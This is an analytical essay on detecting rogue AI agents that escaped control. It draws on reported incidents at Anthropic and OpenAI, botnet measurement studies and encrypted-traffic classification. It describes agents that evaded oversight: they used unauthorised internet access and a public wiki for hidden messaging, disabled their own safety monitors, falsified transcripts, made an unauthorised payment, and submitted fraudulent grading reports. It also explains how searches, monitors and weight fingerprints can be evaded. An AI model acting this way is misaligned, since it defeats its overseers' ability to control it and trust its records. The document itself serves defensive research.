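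A day is fast enough to be useful after a strike, when survivors may double every five days or sooner. But the search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude had also had internet access. Anthropic explained in September that it had relied on an AI agent to search the records to save time. Staff came across the missed transcripts in August while gathering records for METR's planned independent investigation, and found a fourth incident in them. It had happened in January, before the other three.

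The first miss happened because Anthropic never examined the January transcript, so a more careful reading of the 141,006 runs it did examine would not have caught the break-in. The size of the search may have made this gap easy to overlook. But the number of runs searched is little evidence of thoroughness without an independent count of how many runs there should have been.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many. They included all transcripts from the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, as well as training runs, logs of subagents (helper agents that another agent starts), and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A simple scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, that had signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater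 severity.

The simple scan was necessary because of the volume, but it limits the result. Suppose c is the share of relevant transcripts that the search includes, d₁ is the chance that the simple scan flags a transcript containing an incident, and d₂ is the chance that the reviewer recognises it. The chance of finding the incident is

$$P(\text{found}) = c \times d_1 \times d_2$$

If c is 0.95 and the other two are 0.9, the search finds 77% of incidents. A more careful reviewer can't recover the roughly 472 million transcripts that the simple scan discarded. The reviewer also had to be very accurate about harmless transcripts. If it wrongly flagged one in a thousand, people would have had 9,200 false alarms to check.

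AI models can refuse to review evidence of an attack. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in, the leading commercial models refused to process the attack files, apparently because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an openly published Chinese model, on its own machines. Defenders who expect to search millions of records with AI should find out before a strike whether their model will process them.

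### What four out of four can show

The four known incidents served as positive controls. Finding all of them is reassuring, but four is a small number. If a search detects each target independently with probability d, it finds all n of them with probability dⁿ. The lowest value of d that would still give this result at least 5% of the time is

$$d = 0.05^{1/n}$$

For n = 4, that is 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47, so a search that finds only 47% of all incidents would still find all four known ones about one time in twenty.

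| Controls, all found | Lowest detection probability compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 4 | 47% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

At a detection probability of 47%, a search would miss both of two further incidents 28% of the time. Anthropic's search was probably better than that, as 47% is only the lowest detection probability consistent with its result. But the calculation assumes that the four controls are independent and typical of the incidents the search might have missed, and both assumptions are doubtful.

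All four incidents came from evaluations built by one outside partner, Irregular, and all involved internet access that should have been blocked, so a scan that flagged one was likely to flag the others. If the four amount to one control, the lower bound falls to 5%. Anthropic also knew about all four before it designed the wider search, so it would presumably have corrected a method that missed them. The incidents had already been found, by an earlier search or by luck, so they may have been easier to find than most.

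The controls also can't test whether the search should have covered more than the 481 million transcripts. If Anthropic had left out another set of records, the search would still have found all four known cases but missed any in that set.

A better test would use controls that the searchers don't know about. A separate team could write 59 realistic transcripts of many kinds, including some without obvious web addresses, and hide them among the real ones. If the search found them all, defenders could put the detection probability for those kinds of incidents at 95% or more.

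Even a perfect search of Anthropic's transcripts would find only instances that Anthropic had run. In all four incidents, the breakout ended when the run ended, so none was a self-sustaining escape. A stolen copy on a rented machine would leave no transcript with Anthropic, so these scans can't be used to estimate the detection rate for such survivors.

### Who found OpenAI's agents

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's monitoring covered at least some of the right places, and the failure came after alarms went off. OpenAI's technical report describes the sequence, which began in an internal server that supplied software to the agents.

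| Date in 2026 | What somebody noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents probing the research network | Responders traced it to an evaluation and advised that they did not need to stop it |
| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after the server failed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI took the server offline and cancelled the agents' credentials, then resumed the evaluations on 7 July |
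| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion that had peaked on 11–13 July | OpenAI contacted it as a customer the next day |
| 19 July | An OpenAI tool detected suspicious internal activity | OpenAI connected it with Hugging Face on 20 July |

According to OpenAI, Hugging Face had detected and contained the agent before OpenAI identified its own models as the cause. OpenAI reached that conclusion on 20 July, 55 days after the first internal observation in late May. It acknowledges that leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the significance of the agents' messages in early July. If people explain away an alarm while searching for surviving instances, the effect is the same as a false negative.

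The measures of 5 and 6 July resemble a small strike. OpenAI removed the agents' access and closed the routes they had used, but on 8 July agents in the resumed evaluations found a new way to exchange messages and reached the internet again. These agents were newly started rather than survivors, but OpenAI notes that their model had been in training while the earlier message board was available. OpenAI's account does not establish whether the model learned to look for such channels during that time, but if it did, cleaning the server could not have removed that behavior.

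#### The German wiki

Outsiders also found the agents using public websites. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that agents began using DseWiki, a German site for programmers, as a message board in May. A moderator was already deleting their pages in June. Researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who heads the nonprofit Nightingale, found the activity in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agents, and published their findings on 4 September. Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI officials had known for weeks but had not announced it.

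The researchers counted more than 15,000 edits, which they attributed to AI agents because of their speed and intense focus on technical questions. About half the agents had chosen names suggesting a link with OpenAI. Server logs linked much of the activity to Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Agents with ordinary names that wrote only a few messages on a busy site would have been much harder to spot.

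tbreak reports that activity on the German wikis fell after visitors from OpenAI's network addresses appeared on 21 June, but that a few edits continued into early July. It is unclear whether OpenAI acted on what those visitors saw. If it did, its intervention stopped most of the activity but not all of it, and anyone who checked only for a drop in volume would have called it a success.

#### More sites, and different counts

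Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding new sites in the days after the first report. Satter and Seetharaman's *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* reports that by 9 September, six groups of outside investigators had each found previously unreported websites. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18, and Von Arx's group counted 23. The investigators Reuters interviewed agreed there were more than ten, though Reuters couldn't verify every claim.

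Many of the investigators started from DseWiki and searched other sites for identical text posted around the same time, similar usernames, or work on the same obscure questions, such as cancer rates in Iowa. Cloud companies could use shared indicators in much the same way. This method could miss messages left elsewhere by agents that used different names and worked on different questions.

So the number of sites found is a minimum. Von Arx said, "We have no idea how much is out there." Capture-recapture, a method from ecology, could use the overlap between the investigators' lists to roughly estimate how many sites they all missed, but only if the lists were reasonably independent. Six groups that all searched for text from the same wiki would tend to find, and miss, the same sites.

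### How long discovery takes

OpenAI's count also kept growing. Reuters reported on 31 July that the company had found further escapes while reviewing older logs, though one source described them as limited and believed that the agents hadn't left OpenAI's network. In September OpenAI published six more cases under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October its disclosure page listed 19.

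Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June, but that OpenAI did not find or disclose them until months later. In one case, a model made an unauthorised payment from somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet on 26 June, which OpenAI discovered in September. The company had all the records it needed to find the payment in June, so this delay came from not examining them or not recognising what they showed.

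The number of incidents is also a poor guide to how many organisations they affected. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations of misbehaving agents by 26 September. A rising total could mean that incidents were becoming more frequent, or only that OpenAI was searching harder. The Tasmanian fisheries agency could tell whether a change in its catch reflected a change in netting effort because it recorded both. A developer's totals would be much more informative if it also published how many records it had examined each month and which period they came from.

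Delays of this length seem to be normal. The company Manifold Security keeps a ledger of public reports about agents that took harmful actions their operators didn't intend. By 30 October it listed 59 incidents from July 2025 to September 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. The median time from first action to disclosure was 70 days.

That figure can overstate detection time, because a company may spend weeks investigating, repairing systems and warning victims before it publishes anything. Anthropic found three incidents within a day of starting to look and disclosed them six days later, but by then the earliest was about three months old. But the ledger includes only disclosed incidents, so recent ones with long delays are still missing, and the median is shorter now than it will be once they are added.

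Seventy days would be too long to wait after a strike. A population that doubled every five days would grow 16,384-fold in that time, if it found enough computers. Defenders therefore can't wait until companies are ready to announce survivors. They would need an agreement before the strike that lets them see relevant records as companies find them, even while the cause is still uncertain.

The incident reports might not help much with a search. Only 24% of the incidents in the ledger included a full account of the root cause, and only 12% included the exact model and version, according to IT Brew. Without the model and version, another company can't tell whether the stolen weights or unusual requests in its own records belong to the same population.

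### Whether the records are true

A search can also fail because the records are wrong. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts examined in the Hugging Face case, so logs are not always reliable evidence. The investigators could still reconstruct much of the attack from the rest of those transcripts.

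Records can also be missing. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports two cases from early October in which OpenAI's agents switched off or removed monitoring during coding jobs, and one of the agents then denied having done so. OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or tended to evade monitoring. In either case, a period without alerts is evidence that no rogue instance was active only if the monitor was running.

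Automated reviewers also make errors. Anthropic tested whether one of its offline monitors, which reads transcripts after a run, would have caught the first three incidents, and found that it would have caught two. In the PyPI incident, the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated its actions as permitted, flagging only about 1% of them. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, without the model's reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

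A model's reasoning can still help reviewers. In another of the incidents, the monitor would probably have caught nothing if the model hadn't written about the harm it had caused. Running both kinds of review and investigating anything that either flags would have caught all three incidents, but would also have raised more false alarms. Catching two out of three is also very little evidence of how good the monitor is in general. By the same 5% standard, its true detection probability could be as low as 14%.

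OpenAI has had trouble with an automated reviewer too. Forlini describes a case from 6 October in which a model that the company used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings in an evaluation. Defenders who use AI to search for AI should therefore have people check a random sample of the transcripts that the reviewer cleared, as well as those it flagged.

Records kept by third parties are a useful check because an agent is less likely to control them. Investigators could study the messages on DseWiki without access to OpenAI's systems, and Hugging Face had its own evidence of the intrusion. For a surviving instance on a rented machine, the cloud company's bills and traffic records would be more trustworthy than the machine's own logs. If the bill shows ten hours of heavy processor use and the machine's log accounts for only six, investigators should look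 into the other four.

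## Searching compromised machines

Provider records help little when a survivor runs on a private computer whose owner doesn't know it is there. Security researchers have the same problem with botnets, networks of infected computers that take orders from whoever infected them. Researchers count the infected machines in three main ways.

| Method | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over the control server | Machines that try to contact it | Machines that are off, behind a blocking firewall or taking orders from elsewhere |
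| Scanning from outside | Machines that answer a test message | Machines behind a firewall, or listening where the scan doesn't look |
| Inspecting from inside | Machines on which a check finds the program | Machines that nobody checks, and programs that hide from the check |

### Taking over the control server

An infected machine usually finds its control server through a domain name, such as example.com. Researchers who gain control of that name can direct the machines to their own server and record every one that connects, a technique called sinkholing.

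*Your Botnet is My Botnet* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2009) describes how the researchers got machines infected with Torpig, a program that stole passwords and bank details, to contact their own server. Torpig used a new domain name every week, which made it harder to block. Each infected machine calculated the name from the date, so they all got the same one. The researchers worked out the calculation, found that the criminals had not yet registered the .com and .net versions of the names for three coming weeks, and bought them. Their server also had to reply in the way Torpig expected, or the machines would have tried the .biz version, which the criminals already owned.

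The infected machines connected every 20 minutes, and the team recorded the connections for ten days. Then the criminals sent out a new version of Torpig that calculated the domain names differently. They could still reach the machines because Mebroot, the program that had installed Torpig, received commands through other domains. So when a sinkhole stops receiving connections, the machines may be connecting to a different server.

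A rogue AI instance with its own weights doesn't need orders, so it may never contact a server that defenders could take over. Sinkholing would be more useful if the instances shared a resource, such as a message board like the German wiki that OpenAI's agents used. Whoever controlled the board could then record which addresses connected to it.

### Why an address is not a machine

During the ten days, 1,247,642 internet addresses contacted the Torpig sinkhole, but they belonged to only about 182,800 machines. The team could tell because each copy of Torpig sent an identifier, usually calculated from the hard disk's model and serial number. About 2,000 identifiers seemed to belong to more than one machine, so the team also compared operating systems, language settings and Torpig versions. It then removed from its count 114 machines that probably belonged to other researchers or curious outsiders.

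Addresses outnumbered machines because many internet providers periodically change their customers' addresses. One infected machine had 694 addresses in ten days. The practice varies between countries, so ranking countries by the number of addresses would have put them in the wrong order.

| Country | Addresses | Infected machines | Addresses per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 158,209 | 54,627 | 2.9 |
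| Italy | 383,077 | 46,508 | 8.2 |
| Germany | 325,816 | 24,413 | 13.3 |

Shared addresses cause the opposite error. A home router or an office network typically gives all its machines one public address, so ten infected machines in an office can look like one. About 79% of the Torpig machines were behind a router, firewall or something similar. The team identified 9,336 machines that shared 2,753 addresses, so counting addresses would have missed about 70% of those machines.

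The length of the counting period matters too. In any one hour, the number of addresses was within about 1.3% of the number of machines, because few machines change address within an hour. But only about 48,500 machines called in an average hour, roughly 27% of the ten-day total, partly because people switch their computers off. An average day brought 179,866 addresses, very close to the ten-day total of machines. This was probably a coincidence, because the machines that were off that day roughly offset the extra addresses from machines that used several.

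An hourly count after a strike on AI instances would therefore be a reasonable way to follow growth but a poor way to establish that nothing survived. Torpig's identifier might not help either, because virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on shared hardware, often report the same disk serial number by default. Cloud companies mostly rent out virtual machines, so defenders would need the companies' own records to tell the machines apart.

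### Conficker after six years

Conficker, a worm (a program that spreads by itself), began infecting Windows computers in November 2008, after Microsoft had released a patch for the weakness it first exploited. Infected machines tried to contact 250 new domain names a day, and a later version generated 50,000. An industry group registered or blocked most of these names, and the criminals eventually abandoned the botnet. Conficker is therefore an unusually clear example of how fast infections disappear when nobody is maintaining them.

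Nearly a million machines were still infected six years later. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) compared 62 countries using the sinkhole's records from February 2009 to September 2014. For each country, it divided the average number of addresses seen per hour by the number of broadband subscribers. It used hourly counts to avoid counting machines again when their addresses changed. It also discarded the most anomalous tenth of the weekly values, because the sinkhole had sometimes been offline.

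Some distortions were too large to correct. The researchers left out India, where internet providers put many customers behind shared addresses, and Malaysia, where the count dropped for months at a time, probably because of filtering. The count in China fell sharply in late 2010, and the researchers found clues that many machines there might have switched to IPv6, a newer internet address system that the sinkhole couldn't observe. A defender who saw the same drop after a strike could easily mistake it for success.

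After each country's peak, the number of infected machines fell by a roughly constant percentage. With H machines at the peak, the number left t weeks later was

$$N(t)=H\,e^{-\gamma t}$$

In the median country γ was 0.009, which means infections fell by 37% a year, halving every 77 weeks. At that rate, a million infected machines would take about 30 years to dwindle to one.

Countries differed most in their peak number of Conficker infections, which ranged from 0.01% to over 1% of broadband subscribers. The software piracy rate and an index of computing and communications development together accounted for 78% of the variation in peak infections per user of a vulnerable Windows version. Countries with high piracy had peaks about 5.5 times as high as countries with low piracy and a similar index score. One likely reason is that people with pirated copies of Windows often turn off automatic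 updates for fear of losing access to their software.

Asghari and colleagues had less success explaining why some countries cleaned up faster. Several, including Germany and Japan, had national programmes in which internet providers warned infected customers and helped them remove the infection. These programmes had no visible effect on how fast infections declined, but only about seven countries had them, so the study could have missed a modest effect. In many countries Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it infected, so its victims seem to have been less likely than most people to replace their computers. Two North American internet providers said that some customers repeatedly ignored warnings and others were soon infected again.

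Warning owners would probably be far too slow against a rogue AI population that could double in days. Conficker was also easier to deal with in one respect, because nobody was still adapting the worm to keep it on victims' machines.

### Checking from inside

A program running on a machine can examine the machine's files, memory and other programs, so it can find an intruder that never contacts anyone. Microsoft includes a malware removal tool in Windows' automatic updates, which lets it check many computers without their owners doing anything. Asghari and colleagues consider automatic updates and cleanup among the strongest measures available.

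Infected machines are the least likely to run the check properly. Conficker turned off Windows updates and popular antivirus products. Mebroot started before Windows did, and most antivirus tools failed to detect it.

Suppose a check that never misses an infection runs on 80% of all computers and finds 1,000 infected ones. If infected computers are as likely as others to run the check, there are 1,250 in total. But if only 40% of infected computers run it, there are 2,500. Defenders can't distinguish these cases from the check's results alone. Comparing the results with a sinkhole's records could help, because defenders could see what share of the machines contacting the sinkhole had run the check.

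### A botnet that outlasted its takedown

Mozi infects routers, video recorders and other small devices, and it has no central server to take over. Each infected device can spread the program and keeps a list of others. In late 2023 someone, perhaps its creators or the Chinese authorities, sent an update that removed Mozi from infected devices and shut down its network activity. Many people described this as a complete takedown.

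In 2025, however, *MoZombie* (Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen) still counted an average of 12,501 infected devices a day. Earlier studies had found about 17,000 a day in 2022 and between 10,000 and 20,000 in 2019. The similar counts could mean that the takedown failed from the start or that Mozi shrank sharply and grew back. Either way, defenders who stopped looking in 2023 would have been wrong to think it was gone.

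The researchers counted infected devices in several ways, so the study helps in judging how much each method misses. They asked infected devices for their lists of others, then asked the devices on those lists. They also monitored more than 2,000 internet addresses that responded to any connection, to detect devices looking for new victims. The lists contained 172,706 infected addresses that had never tried to infect the monitored ones. But a larger set of about 80,000 addresses had received traffic from all but 6,065 of those infected addresses. Most of the missing devices had been active all along, but the first set of monitored addresses was too small to detect them.

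Half of the Mozi infections lasted less than about ten and a half hours, but new ones replaced them. Some devices were probably reinfected because nobody had fixed the weakness that let Mozi in. At one Pakistani internet provider, the number of addresses spreading Mozi rose from 4 to 1,014 after early September 2025. The researchers found no sign that anyone was still updating the program, and suspect somebody had connected old, vulnerable devices to the network.

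### Counting open model servers

No comparable count exists for rogue AI, but researchers have counted computers on which ordinary people run language models. Ollama, a free program for running a model on one's own machine, accepts connections only from that machine by default. Owners can open it to the whole internet by changing one setting, and many do, often without a password. A scanner can then find the machine and list its models. The researchers were not looking for a rogue AI population in any of the counts below, and they did not find one.

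*Silent Brothers*, a joint project between SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that continuously scans the internet, reports the largest count. The project found 175,108 machines in 130 countries over 293 days. The Hacker News (2026) reported in January that a little over 30% of the machines were in China. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned every day for a year and counted a similar total. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) gives the number for a single day.

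| Count | Period | Total found | Found on one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | 175,108 | Not reported |
| Xu and colleagues | 362 days | 152,137 | 13,254 on average |
| Censys | One day in September 2025 | Not applicable | 21,100, or 10,600 without likely decoys |

On a given day, fewer than a tenth of the year's total open servers are open. In the year-long study, 26% of addresses appeared on only one day and half appeared on five days or fewer, while about 10% appeared on at least 90. SentinelLABS found a similar pattern, with 13% of machines accounting for nearly 76% of its observations. Some of this turnover is probably not real, because Xu and colleagues counted addresses rather than machines. A home computer whose address changed every day would have looked like hundreds of short-lived servers.

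Decoys are a large source of false positives. Researchers and security companies set up honeypots, machines that imitate vulnerable ones to attract attackers. Censys noticed that over 70% of the Ollama machines on one of Amazon's networks appeared to offer at least 49 services, while none at the hosting company Hetzner offered more than 26. It removed every machine with more than 45 services as a likely decoy, which cut its count by about half. This filter may have missed some decoys and removed a few real machines.

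The scans also miss many machines. Xu and colleagues tried only Ollama's usual port, a numbered channel on which a program listens for connections, and only the older kind of internet address. Censys, which checks all ports, found over a quarter of the servers on other ports. No outside scan can find a server that keeps Ollama's default of accepting only local connections or sits behind a firewall, and these scans didn't look for other programs that run models. An AI instance doesn't need to accept connections from strangers, so scans like these would probably find few survivors.

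They may be most useful to defenders for showing what ordinary model use looks like. Thousands of people openly run models at any time, and presumably many more run them privately. Finding who is responsible for a server can be hard. SentinelLABS, for example, could not identify the network type for 16% to 19% of the machines.

A surviving agent that depends on a hosted model might also use open servers after its developer cut off its access. SentinelLABS warns that criminals can use these servers without paying or having an account. However, only about 1,500 of the 10,600 servers answered when Censys sent them test questions.

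### What a model adds to a machine

A running model takes up disk space and memory and uses electricity. Its file size depends on how many parameters it has and how many bits the file uses to store each one:

$$\text{size in gigabytes}\approx\frac{\text{parameters in billions}\times\text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

Palisade's model has 122 billion parameters and takes up 119 gigabytes, or about 8 bits per parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. To run quickly, a model needs a graphics processor with enough memory to hold all of it, plus some for the text it is working on.

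| What is on the machine | Disk | Graphics memory | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large running model | 119 GB | At least 119 GB, usually across several processors | High while it works |
| Small running model, 8 billion parameters at 4 bits | 4 GB | A little over 4 GB | Like a demanding game |
| Agent that calls a hosted model | Perhaps a few megabytes | None | Barely noticeable |
| Dormant copy | Same as the running model | None | None |

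A large instance should be fairly easy to find on an office computer or an ordinary web server. A graphics processor designed for data centres can draw about 700 watts at full power, or nearly 17 kilowatt-hours a day. In a data centre full of such processors, though, one more would hardly stand out. Power use also falls when the instance is idle, but the model usually stays in memory, so checking memory would be more reliable than measuring power use.

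Small models are much harder to distinguish from ordinary activity. About 87% of the running models in Censys's survey took up 10 gigabytes or less, and only about 0.35% took up more than 100. A search for very large files and busy data-centre processors would therefore miss most of the models that people run. Lowering the file-size threshold to 4 gigabytes would find more of them, but it would also flag films, games and backups.

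An agent that calls a hosted model has a program, text files and an access key, all of which could look like part of an employee's own automation. The agent's regular requests to the model may be the easiest sign to find.

### Copies that do nothing

Neither a sinkhole nor an outside scan can find a dormant copy, however long the search lasts, because the copy sends nothing. If three of twenty survivors are dormant, both methods would miss those three even if they worked perfectly.

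The botnet studies therefore make searches for rogue AI look easier than they would be. Researchers could count the infected machines because they sent network traffic so often. Torpig contacted its server every 20 minutes, and Mozi devices constantly search for others to infect.

Finding a dormant copy requires examining disks, including backups and drives that are normally disconnected. A company that knows what equipment it owns can realistically do this, but it is hardly possible for every private computer. Defenders may have more success looking for whatever would start the copy, such as a scheduled task or an agent that has the file's location. This wouldn't help if a person intended to start the copy by hand.

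### Why a changed file no longer matches

The obvious way to look for stolen weights is to compare file fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short number computed from the whole file, and defenders search for other files with the same number. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit number, so two different files practically never match by accident. An exact copy has the same fingerprint whatever its name or location.

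The calculation also scrambles its input, so changing a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the result, and the fingerprints of two nearly identical files are no more alike than those of two unrelated ones. This helps detect tampering but is a serious weakness when searching for a model, because people routinely change model files for harmless reasons. They often reduce the number of bits per parameter to fit the model on a smaller machine. SentinelLABS found that 4-bit formats accounted for 72% of the compressed and uncompressed formats it observed. Compressing a 16-bit model to 4 bits changes nearly the whole file, yet the model still works much as before.

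Defenders could prepare for some changes to the file by making common compressed versions of the model and fingerprinting those too. They could also fingerprint the file in small pieces, which would still identify most of it after somebody split it or changed a few parameters. Further training would defeat both methods if it changed parameters throughout the file. Comparing the parameters directly might still work, because a lightly retrained or compressed model should remain numerically close to the original. But this takes more computing than matching fingerprints, and defenders must be able to read the file.

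Mohammed and colleagues had a similar difficulty with Mozi. They collected 413 samples, most of them compressed in a way that made them hard to unpack. They ran samples in an isolated environment, waited for each program to unpack itself, and copied it from memory. This worked for 347 samples, and when they compared the text inside, they found only five variants. An encrypted model normally has to be decrypted in memory before it can run, so defenders with access to a running machine could try to copy it from memory too. This would not work on an encrypted dormant copy, which defenders might notice only as a large unexplained file.

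## Searching encrypted network traffic

Investigators can watch a machine's connections without access to the machine. Internet providers, companies and cloud operators can record the traffic that crosses their networks. Programs encrypt most of this traffic with TLS, the protocol that "https" websites use, so an observer can't read the contents. The observer can still see which IP addresses exchange data, often the name of the website, how much data goes each way, and the size and timing of each packet.

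TLS hides the words in a message but gives away their length, because encryption usually adds only a constant number of bytes, C:

$$\text{size}(\text{encrypted}) = \text{size}(\text{original}) + C$$

| What stays visible | What it might reveal about an AI instance | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses at each end | Calls to a hosted model | Anyone else who uses that model |
| Total volume | Copying of a model's weights | Backups, films, downloads of open models |
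| Packet sizes and gaps | A model's reply arriving piece by piece | An ordinary chat with a model |
| Pattern of connections over hours or days | An agent calling a model again and again | Scheduled programs, coding assistants |

Copying a large model should be the easiest of these to notice. The 119-gigabyte model in Palisade's experiments would take about 16 minutes to send over a connection of one gigabit per second, and more than two and a half hours at a tenth of that speed. An office computer that suddenly sent that much data would stand out, and defenders could use the destination address to decide where to look next. But transfers of that size are routine in a data centre. A small model of 4 gigabytes would be hard to notice almost anywhere, and the text files of an agent that uses a hosted model would be practically impossible to notice. The copying may also have happened weeks before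 the strike, in which case defenders could find it only if the operator had kept its traffic records.

A model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many services stream the reply, sending each token as soon as it is ready, so the packets show roughly how long each token is and how long it took to produce. This pattern appears in network traffic only when the model and the program using it are on different machines. In the earlier example of forty agents that share three servers, an observer might see the agents' requests converge on those servers. An instance that runs its own weights on its own machine produces no such traffic, though its other connections remain visible.

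### What the experiments classified

In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could tell from a model's streamed reply that somebody had asked about one topic, the legality of money laundering. They sent 100 wordings of the question, 100 times each, to 28 commercial models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. For each reply, they recorded only the packet sizes and the time between packets. They trained three kinds of classifier to separate the replies about money laundering from the rest, and tested them on 20 wordings left out of the training.

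Each classifier's score is the area under its precision-recall curve, which is high when the classifier finds most of the targets and raises few false alarms. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing would score about 50% on this data. The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models, and between 71% and 84% on the six hardest, which came from Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

Questions about money laundering were almost as common in the data as unrelated ones. They would be much rarer in real traffic, so McDonald and Bar Or also projected what share of alarms would be correct with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. That share depends on how many of the money laundering conversations the eavesdropper tries to find.

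| Model | Score | Alarms right when finding 5% of targets | When finding 20% | When finding 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, hosted by OpenAI | 98.0% | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, hosted by Microsoft | 93.4% | 100% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o, hosted by Microsoft | 90.1% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 71.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

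The 100% figures are less certain than they look. The 10.5% in the table is what a single false alarm would produce if each test included about 2,340 unrelated conversations, a fifth of the Quora set. A classifier with an actual false-alarm rate of 0.13%, or about 13 per 10,000 conversations, would still have about a one in twenty chance of raising none in 2,340. If it found half the targets, only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the projections conservatively.

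#### After providers added padding

McDonald and Bar Or collected all their main results before the providers responded. They began warning the providers in June 2025, and OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced defences between August and October. OpenAI and Microsoft add text of random length to each piece of a streamed reply, so that the piece's size no longer reveals the token's length.

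In a test on Microsoft's GPT-4o mini, this padding lowered the score from 97.5% to 92.9%. In separate tests on OpenAI's version, sending tokens in groups of five lowered the score from 98.2% to 94.8%, and mixing in fake packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3%. McDonald and Bar Or think padding probably removes the practical risk from current methods, even though the classifier still did far better than guessing.

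They may well be right, because a small drop in the score can make detection much less useful when targets are rare. In the table, the scores for GPT-4.1 mini and Microsoft's GPT-4o mini differ by less than five percentage points, yet at the setting that finds 20% of targets, the share of correct alarms falls from 100% to 1.5%.

*NetEcho* (2025) examined seven ways in which companies offer language models and found that existing countermeasures against eavesdropping still leaked information. Its system tries to reconstruct both sides of a conversation, and by its own measure succeeded 95% of the time on average. After a strike, defenders would be the ones eavesdropping, so padding that protects ordinary users would also protect a rogue agent on the same service.

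#### Recognising agents

Other researchers have tried to identify the software behind the traffic instead of the topic. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) presents AgentPrint, a system that tries to recognise which AI agent a person is using. It divides the encrypted traffic between the person and the agent into short slices of time and learns the pattern each agent produces. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved agents on company computers, gives AgentPrint's F1 score as 0.866. The F1 score combines the share of targets found with the share of alarms that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

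AgentPrint was trained on requests that made each agent do its main job. An email-writing agent that answers a casual question about health may produce no distinctive traffic. A survivor might also do things that its developer never recorded, or have no human user, and so no user connection for AgentPrint to observe.

*Detecting Shadow AI* also cites a large benchmark in which classifiers identified the underlying model with 97.7% balanced accuracy (the success rate averaged across the models). It reports that Weiss and colleagues earlier used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of assistants' replies and infer the topic of 53%.

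The first message a program sends when it opens a TLS connection can also help identify it, because the message's format depends on the program's software library. Many unrelated programs use the same library, though. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) notes that earlier work with these messages had only separated bots from humans, and proposes combining signals from several layers of an agent's behaviour when it visits a website.

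These experiments show that encrypted traffic carries usable information about known models and agents under controlled conditions. None of them tested for rogue instances or transfers of weights. A real network searched after a strike would carry far more innocent traffic than any of them included.

### Ten million machines and a hundred targets

Suppose a network has 10 million hosts (connected machines), of which 100 run a rogue instance. A traffic test flags 90% of the rogue hosts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. It finds 90 of the 100 rogue instances but also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so 0.9% of its alarms are right. In general, if a fraction π of hosts are targets, s is the share of targets that the test flags and f is the share of other hosts that it wrongly flags, then

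$$P(\text{target}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{s\pi}{s\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

A second test can help greatly if its errors are independent of the first test's. If it had the same error rates and were run only on the flagged hosts, it would flag 81 rogue instances and raise 10 false alarms.

The tests' errors are seldom that independent. A test of packet timing and a test of how often a machine calls a model might both wrongly flag a coding assistant that works all day. If the second test also flags a tenth of the first test's false alarms, about 1,000 innocent machines are still flagged.

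| Procedure | Rogue instances found | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 90 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Two tests with independent errors | 81 | 19 | 10 | 89% |
| Two tests that share a tenth of the first one's false alarms | 81 | 19 | 1,010 | 7% |

A strike makes detection harder because it leaves fewer instances to find. If only one survives, even two independent tests would produce about ten false alarms and, on average, less than one true alarm. Counting alarms wouldn't show whether the strike had worked either. With one test and twenty survivors, the defenders would expect 18 true alarms and 10,000 false ones, but the number of false alarms would vary by about 100 from chance alone.

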